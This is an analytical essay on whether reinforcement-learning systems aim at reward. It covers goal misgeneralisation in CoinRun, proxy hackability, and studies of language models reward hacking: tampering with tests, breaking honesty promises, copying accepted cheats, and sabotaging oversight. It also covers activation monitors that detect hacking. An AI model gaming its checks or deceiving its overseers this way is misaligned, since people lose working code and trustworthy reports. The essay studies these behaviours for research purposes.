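The last condition excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose someone wants exactly one cup of coffee, so that one cup is worth 1 and any other number is worth 0. They prefer a first cup to nothing, but after that cup they prefer nothing to a second. Because the first cup reverses the preference, γ would have to be −1, which the condition does not allow. A designer can avoid this problem by including the number of cups so far in what the system observes.

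Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept the theorem but doubt that every reasonable goal meets its conditions. Completeness requires that any two things be comparable, but happiness and justice may not be. Independence excludes some common attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is a one-in-four chance of getting the first pair, so independence requires the same choice both times. Abel and colleagues also cite a proof that rewards of this kind cannot express some goals that involve several criteria. They recommend treating reward as one of several languages for describing goals.

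Even if every goal could be expressed as a reward, a system trained on that reward might not acquire the goal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the system's own preferences from those of the designer who writes the reward. Their theorem applies to both, but it does not show that training will give the system the designer's preferences.

### Trained by reward, or seeking it?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, primarily want reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward changes the robot's network so that it does similar things more often in similar situations. The network was probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with those. If the robot later discovers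 what the button does, it may have no reason to press it.

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this is not enough reason to expect reward optimisers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot trained in a room with blue walls, every reward would come with blue walls, but nobody would expect the robot to seek them. Similarly, people use contraception even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes.

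The argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly, and it works less well for systems that plan. Butlin describes a program called R-Max, which learns a table of the reward to expect in each situation and then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total. If the table listed a high reward for pressing the button, R-Max would press it. Replying to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, the writer gwern said that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

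Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, raised a different objection in the comments on Turner's essay. A system that understands its situation can get more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour systems that do this. For example, if human raters slightly prefer long answers, a model that predicts their reactions will score higher than one that only tries to be correct. The researcher Steve Byrnes replied that a system might come to want the completed task, the reward or both, depending on its early experience, and might then avoid situations that would change what it wants. Byrnes would claim only that such systems will not necessarily seek reward. Turner's argument supports this weaker claim well, but it does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely.

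Turner acknowledged in 2022 that language models make the prediction harder still. Unlike the rubbish robot, which starts with no concept of reward, a language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. It may be able to reason about what will score well, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning.

Another forum post, *two notions of a goal*, suggests that reward is a goal in the sense of a success metric, which measures how well things are going, but not in the sense of a target state, which is something a system pursues, such as an ice cream. Once training stops, a network pursues its target states and no longer needs the metric. An animal that learns throughout its life needs a common measure to weigh the rewards it knows about against the chance of finding better ones. The distinction is helpful, but for most current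 networks it leaves open whether the metric belongs to the system or only to its training procedure.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. Getting the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward, much as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds.

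When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the network still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which a system gets stuck or moves at random in a new situation.

The network sometimes collected the coin on its way, so counting coins can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment. Their network got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that just moved right with random jumps. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it survived longer. Its behaviour when it missed a coin is more revealing. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it.

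The network might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than to go right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The network went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. But the value function used in its training gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The policy and the value function had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

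A proxy can also be a means to the intended end. In another of their games, the network needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

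More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun network much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the network go for coins wherever they were.

### What newer studies add

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proved that training for the highest average reward can leave a wrong goal in place if the levels that expose it are rare enough. Suppose one level in 10,000 has its coin away from the end, and a network that always runs right misses the coin on all such levels. It still gets 99.99% of the possible reward. On each level it fails, its regret (the best possible reward minus its own) is the full 10 points. A method that minimises the largest expected regret would therefore concentrate on these levels,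 and the paper proves that achieving this minimum would prevent the network from learning the wrong goal. The method needs training levels where the two goals require different behaviour, which designers may not think to include.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals networks pursue when their training is consistent with more than one. They trained 108 networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the networks on another object. Finally, they tested each network in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

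They wanted to know whether these choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. If so, it should be possible to give each object a score such that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

For example, if a red cross scores 2, a red ring 1 and a blue ring 0, the network should choose the cross over the red ring 73% of the time and over the blue ring 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training didn't require this consistency, since the networks had never had to choose between most of these objects.

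Shape usually influenced these networks' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where a network trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So we cannot assume that all networks have the same preferences. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If this also happens in language models, which are trained in several stages, the last stage alone may not determine what they pursue.

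### Three ways to identify the goal

Whether the CoinRun network had the goal of getting the coin and failed, or the goal of going right and succeeded, depends on what makes something a system's goal.

| What fixes the goal | Goal of the CoinRun network | Running past the coin is |
|---|---|---|
| What training selected for | Getting the coin | A failure |
| Internal states that guide action | Unknown, and possibly none | Whatever those states imply |
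| The best explanation of its behaviour | Going right | A success |

The reasoning that teleosemantics applies to cows and grass suggests that the goal is the coin. Moving right helped during training only because the coin was there. Butlin's account supports the same answer, since it explains a system's actions by their contribution to reward, and only the coin earned any. But if training fixes the goal, goal misgeneralisation is impossible by definition, because a network that ran skilfully in the wrong direction would still have the coin as its goal. Butlin avoids part of this problem by distinguishing this sense of "goal" from goal-directed behaviour in animals, which the account does not try to explain.

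Another approach is to look inside the network for states that direct its movements. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found 11 channels, or sets of units, that tracked the position of a piece of cheese in a maze. Changing their activations could steer the network towards a chosen square. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. The steering is good evidence that an internal state represented a destination. A similar search in the CoinRun policy might find a state that represents the end of the level, or only a set of responses such as "move right" and "jump at obstacles". If it found only responses, we might deny that the network had a goal, however purposeful it looked.

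Under Dennett's intentional stance, a system's behaviour settles which goals to attribute to it. Taking this stance means treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is a strategy for prediction and assumes nothing about the system's real nature. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends the stance for AI systems because it lets researchers describe behaviour precisely without settling whether the systems have minds. For CoinRun, "it wants to go right" predicts the network's behaviour much better than "it wants the coin".

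Langosco and colleagues make this idea mathematical by comparing how probable a system's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, they moved the target and considered a path to its old position. This path was millions of times more probable if the system was pursuing a goal. A path that got stuck was more probable if the system was following an arbitrary rule. They count a system as misgeneralising if it passes this test for having a goal but earns little reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define how little.

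*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intentions. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway. We could apply this test to CoinRun by guaranteeing a network the coin no matter where it moves. If the network learns to stop running right, the coin was the reason it ran. But a network whose weights no longer change might keep running right because it cannot respond to the guarantee.

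The intentional stance has a further difficulty, because beliefs and desires explain behaviour only together. Perhaps the CoinRun network wants the coin but believes that coins are always further to the right, which would explain why it runs past the coin and through the wall. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a related problem about a mouse in a maze, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how we model the system and its possible goals. This goes too far, because the passable wall separated two descriptions of the CoinRun policy that had fitted equally well, and looking inside the network might separate others. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as with any generalisation.

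We can usually work out what an animal believes because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we have no comparable knowledge of language models, so we often have to guess both their beliefs and their goals. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's false statement may be trying to help but be mistaken about the facts, or it may know the statement is false and be trying to please the user.

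## What does reward hacking show about a system's aims?

A chatbot that agrees with a false statement may be mistaken or may be trying to please, and we can't tell which from its answer alone. Cheating seems to be clearer evidence of an aim. Suppose engineers ask a model to repair a program and score the program by how many tests it passes. If the model tampers with the tests and gets a perfect score without fixing the program, the obvious explanation is that it wanted the score.

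Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is scoring well on the given objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A system can do this without any idea of what its designers wanted. In a well-known case from 2016, a program trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. It had learned nothing about boats or races in general, so it could hardly have recognised that it was defeating the objective's purpose. Before we infer an aim from reward hacking, we need to know how much of the behaviour the reward alone explains.

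### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy could make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

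J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A system that switched from policy π′ to policy π would score higher on the proxy but do worse by the true standard. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although two clean rooms are better than one. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. It sometimes gives a better choice the same score as a worse one, but never a lower score.

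That holds only if the robot definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't. Suppose it can also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. This earns 0.5 on average under both the true reward and the proxy that omits the kitchen. Cleaning the kitchen for certain earns a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks the coin toss above cleaning the kitchen while the true reward ranks it below.

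Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If a system can choose any policy, including random ones, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. The same is true if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy. However, a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the system has only a finite list of policies to choose from, as the robot did before it had a coin.

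The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a dish-washing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though nobody expects it to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may never lead to a hack. But the theorem means that almost every proxy leaves some room for one, so a hack doesn't necessarily show that the designer was careless or the system is strange.

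### Goodhart's law and the proxy theorem

Economists have a similar idea in Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a university department that counts publications may end up with many versions of the same paper.

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analyzed mathematically what happens when a system maximizes a proxy for what people value. In their model, the true value of a situation depends on several features, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. They proved that as the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it omits falls to its lowest possible level, because the system can trade whatever is left of an omitted feature for more of one the proxy includes.

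Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best situation has both features at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Suppose we start with both at 3 and maximise x, giving up beauty only when we have to:

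| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, so the true value rises with the proxy. After that, each small gain in x requires giving up more and more y. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.05 and lowers the true value by about 0.65.

The outcome is worse than where we started, but it would have been better if both features had started at 2, since 4.25 is more than 4. Neth uses this to criticise a second theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under a condition called compactness, the true value eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If y could drop to −10, x would rise only to 4.32 and the true value would be about −5.7. In the example y cannot fall below 0, so we cannot tell from the theorem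 whether maximising the proxy leaves us worse off than when we started.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any limit to how bad things can get, although overshooting can happen with such a limit too. Neth's replacement, "Actual Balance", compares the outcome with the starting point. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. This is true if we start at (3, 3) and false if we start at (2, 2), which is the right answer in both cases.

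These results apply to any process that keeps raising the proxy, including a committee, natural selection or gradient descent. They don't depend on what the optimiser believes or wants, so we can use them to predict hacks but not to determine whether a system that hacks has an aim.

### Rewarding the means

A designer can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse an example with three situations, which we can picture as winter, sowing and harvest on a farm. A day of winter is worth 0, a day of sowing is worth −1, and a harvest is worth 100. Each harvest requires a day of sowing first and is followed by a winter that lasts 98 days on average. A farmer who sows and harvests whenever possible averages 99 every 100 days, or 0.99 a day.

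Suppose the designer gives sowing a reward of 5, because it leads to the harvest. The sensible plan scores 105 every 100 days, or 1.05 a day. Sowing every day scores 5 a day. A system that maximises this reward will never harvest, and its true result is −1 a day, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect if the harvest is valuable enough and the winter long enough.

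If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy them more, or she may only want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from choices assumes that people choose what is rewarding at the time. Marklund and colleagues show that when people choose with the future in mind, this method can mistake the value of a situation for its reward.

In the game with keys and chests described earlier, a network learned to collect useless keys although only chests earned a reward. In reward hacking, the reward itself is wrong, so if the game had rewarded keys by mistake, a system could collect them for ever and be maximising its reward.

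Most known reward hacks do little harm, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. But they prove that, under conditions they consider natural, maximising a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough.

### How often do language models cheat?

Unlike the boat-racing program, language models can usually describe what their users want, but they still cheat. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a customer-service model had to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with angry customers than with friendly ones. In another, a sales model could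 reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

Every model they tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. (All three date from 2025, and newer models may differ.)

To find out whether training was responsible, they compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% would take a rate of 20% to 54%. The increase averaged 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had been on programming.

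Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both high and low reasoning effort cheated more at high effort, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning, which counts somewhat against the idea that cheating always results from calculation.

In 2025 the research group Palisade asked language models to beat a strong chess program, and some reasoning models cheated when they were losing. Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025) found similar behaviour in noughts and crosses against an opponent that played perfectly. Most of the cheating involved interfering with the game itself. When the instructions stressed not losing, models often quit. Quitting follows that instruction literally, so a hack can come from the wording of a task as well as from an aim of winning.

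METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts at a broad set of software tasks. It cheated over 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, and in every attempt at one of them. METR suggests this was partly because o3 could see exactly how those tasks were scored. The people who tried METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. The problem has continued since o3. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an Anthropic agent cheated after its instructions had ruled out cheating and workarounds.

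### Three readings of a hack

There are at least three ways to understand a model that cheats. It may be aiming at reward and be right about how to get it. It may misrepresent the task, for example by taking "pass the tests" to be all that the user wants. Or it may have no aim, only habits that training reinforced. The readings lead to different predictions:

| Test | It aims at reward | It misrepresents the task | It has only habits |
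|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the user wanted this | It may say no | It should say yes | No firm prediction |
| Explain the task more clearly | It should still cheat if cheating pays | It should stop | It may carry on |
| Change its beliefs about what the grader rewards | Its behaviour should follow | It should change only if it takes the grader to speak for the user | Little should change |
| Make the cheat impossible | It should stop once it knows | It should stop once it knows | It may try anyway |

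METR's evidence counts against misrepresentation in many cases. After o3 planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the task was supposed to help scientists with real research. But on some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misrepresentation may explain those cases.

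The "no" answers are also limited evidence, because they show only that, when METR asked, o3 had the information that its plan was unwanted. That information may have played no part when o3 was making the plan. Probes have the same limit, since they can show that a system has information without showing that the system uses it.

Habit explains another of METR's observations better than a desire for reward does. In one task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere within reach and tried to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like something o3 had picked up in training. A system that wanted reward could make the same mistake, but we would expect it to give up once it found nothing. As METR points out, o3 also received no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so whatever made it cheat came from earlier training.

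### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the first reading directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever scores it and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. A model that gets high rewards without representing the grader does not count, which is the distinction Turner drew.

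Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking its promise to a supervisor that it would be honest.

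| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved as the first reading predicts, and did so much more strongly than the early version. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, and one with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar numbers in both columns. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of an open model that others had trained to hack rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

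This is the best evidence so far that some hacking depends on a representation of what earns reward. It suggests that, at least in this case, Christiano was right to expect training to favour systems that predict what will score well. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them. The method also doesn't distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking may depend on the situation, so a model might seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats.

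### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that a model's tendency to cheat depends a great deal on the other agents around it. We would not expect this if the tendency were simply stored in the model's weights. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of one OpenAI model.

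When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights did not change between these conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models tested. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

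Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its context. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Among agents working alone with no cheat to copy, a single sentence explaining that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams with an empty record and without that sentence.

Vaid's explanation is that acceptance acts as permission. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and a probe on a small open model gave the explanation some support. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, the model's activations scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so the probe adds little evidence beyond the experiments with labels.

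Those experiments also fit the first reading, because an agent can learn from "accepted" what will score. Neither explanation is complete, since most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it "rejected". Vaid notes that the record also showed them a working method when every honest solution had failed.

The effect could be short-lived. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the agents had acquired an aim, most of it was gone when the conversation ended. It seems better to say that their weights disposed them to cheat in some circumstances, which the conversation provided.

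### Has a hacking system malfunctioned?

Teleosemantics suggests that a model has not malfunctioned when it cheats to pass its tests. If the function of its internal states depends on what training rewarded, and training rewarded passing the tests, then the model is doing what it has the function of doing. The designer made the error by rewarding the wrong thing. By the same standard, KataGo does malfunction when it misjudges a ring of stones, because it loses the game.

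This seems right for hacks that earned rewards in training. A system might have a state that becomes active whenever a program is going to pass its tests. If training also rewarded programs that cheated, the state's function is to indicate passing, and it is accurate when a cheat is about to succeed. But if nobody could have cheated on the tests used in training, only correct programs passed, and the state may have the function of indicating correctness. If it then becomes active for a cheat after training, it misrepresents the program as correct, and the second reading is true.

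We therefore need to know whether a model hacked during training, and outsiders usually can't find out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the cheating they saw came from hacks that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

Developers also train models to follow instructions. A model that cheats after its user has forbidden it may be fulfilling a function it acquired in one stage of training while failing at a function it acquired in another. METR thinks its tasks resemble the stage that rewards scores more closely than the stage that rewards compliance, which would explain why models so often cheat despite the instruction.

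One could also reject the premise and say that an artefact's function is what people made it for. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is faulty, even if the factory's inspectors passed every alarm that made a noise. On this view, a hacking model has malfunctioned, and its designer has also made an error. I think we can use both senses of "function" if we say which one we mean. The first helps us predict what the model will do next, and the second helps us decide whether to repair it.

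### Does it matter whether cheating is allowed?

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when they let a model learn to hack in training environments of the kind the company uses for its products, it also began to misbehave in other ways. The habit reading would not lead us to expect this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite this study and another from 2025 for such effects, including sabotaging code and oversight, deceiving people about the use of tools, and pretending to share the developers' aims. The misbehaviour spread less when the training prompts presented hacking as permitted.

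A habit of tampering with tests should not make a model deceptive, because deception is a different action in a different setting. We learn more from the permitted framing. Training rewarded the same kind of cheating with or without it, but cheating broke a rule only without it. If the model represented its own behaviour as a violation without the framing and as following instructions with it, we can understand why cheating would encourage other violations only in the first case.

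A defender of the habit reading can reply that the permission was part of the model's input, so the model may have learned to misbehave when that sentence appears. On this account, removing the sentence would also remove the misbehaviour, whatever the sentence meant. Researchers can test this by substituting an equally distinctive sentence that has nothing to do with permission. If it prevents the wider misbehaviour just as well, the meaning is irrelevant. They can also check whether the model still hacks without the sentence. If it hacks but doesn't deceive or sabotage, it has kept the habit and lost only the wider effects.

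Content could help explain what a network does even though only the numbers in the network cause its outputs, and those numbers would have the same effects whatever they were about. A similar point applies to brains, and we still explain what people do by what they believe. Content belongs in the explanation if it captures a pattern that we would otherwise miss. Here the pattern would be that many different ways of granting permission have the same effect, while similar sentences that grant none do not.

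The Anthropic result is good evidence for such a pattern but does not establish it on its own. Vaid's experiments add some support, since changing the status of a cheat changed how often agents copied it. But Højmark and colleagues call this kind of framing a partial remedy and cite a 2026 study in which models still generalised badly.

### States that come before a hack

The readings make claims about what happens inside a model, so researchers should be able to check them there. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) began with a model that almost never hacked. They ran invented examples of reasoning through it and trained a monitor on its activations. The examples included decisions to cheat, cheats that were considered and rejected, and reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the monitor had to distinguish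 deciding to cheat from only thinking about it.

They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. It flagged every response that their rules had labelled a hack and 14 that the rules had labelled honest, but ten of those 14 contained reasoning about cheating. With a related method that used no labels, they found that the model's internal states shifted towards patterns typical of hacking before the first word that a judge had marked as part of a hack. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) likewise found that signs of hacking often appear in a model's activations earlier than in its final output.

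An early signal might accompany the hack without helping to cause it, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu pushed the activations in the direction that lowered the monitor's score. Hacking fell from 37.5% of responses to none. The model kept all the honest answers that had already passed the tests, although more of its responses ended without an answer. The model was evidently using something in that direction when it hacked. This fits poorly with the idea that it honestly misunderstood the task, since it had read a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to exploit them. The result does not show whether the direction represents reward, a broken rule or just a way to get past the tests.

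States that aren't about tests also seem to influence hacking. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories to find a direction for that emotion. They stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

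Anthropic's summary of the same name (2026) describes programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, activity in the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, was highest when the model considered cheating, and fell once its cheat passed the tests. The model cheated more when the researchers artificially increased this activity, and less when they increased "calm".

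None of the three readings includes a state like desperation, which is neither an aim nor a belief about what the user wants. In people, desperation changes what they are willing to do for the aims they already have, and something similar may be true here. It may also be hard to see from outside. In some cases where the researchers had increased "desperate", the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated.
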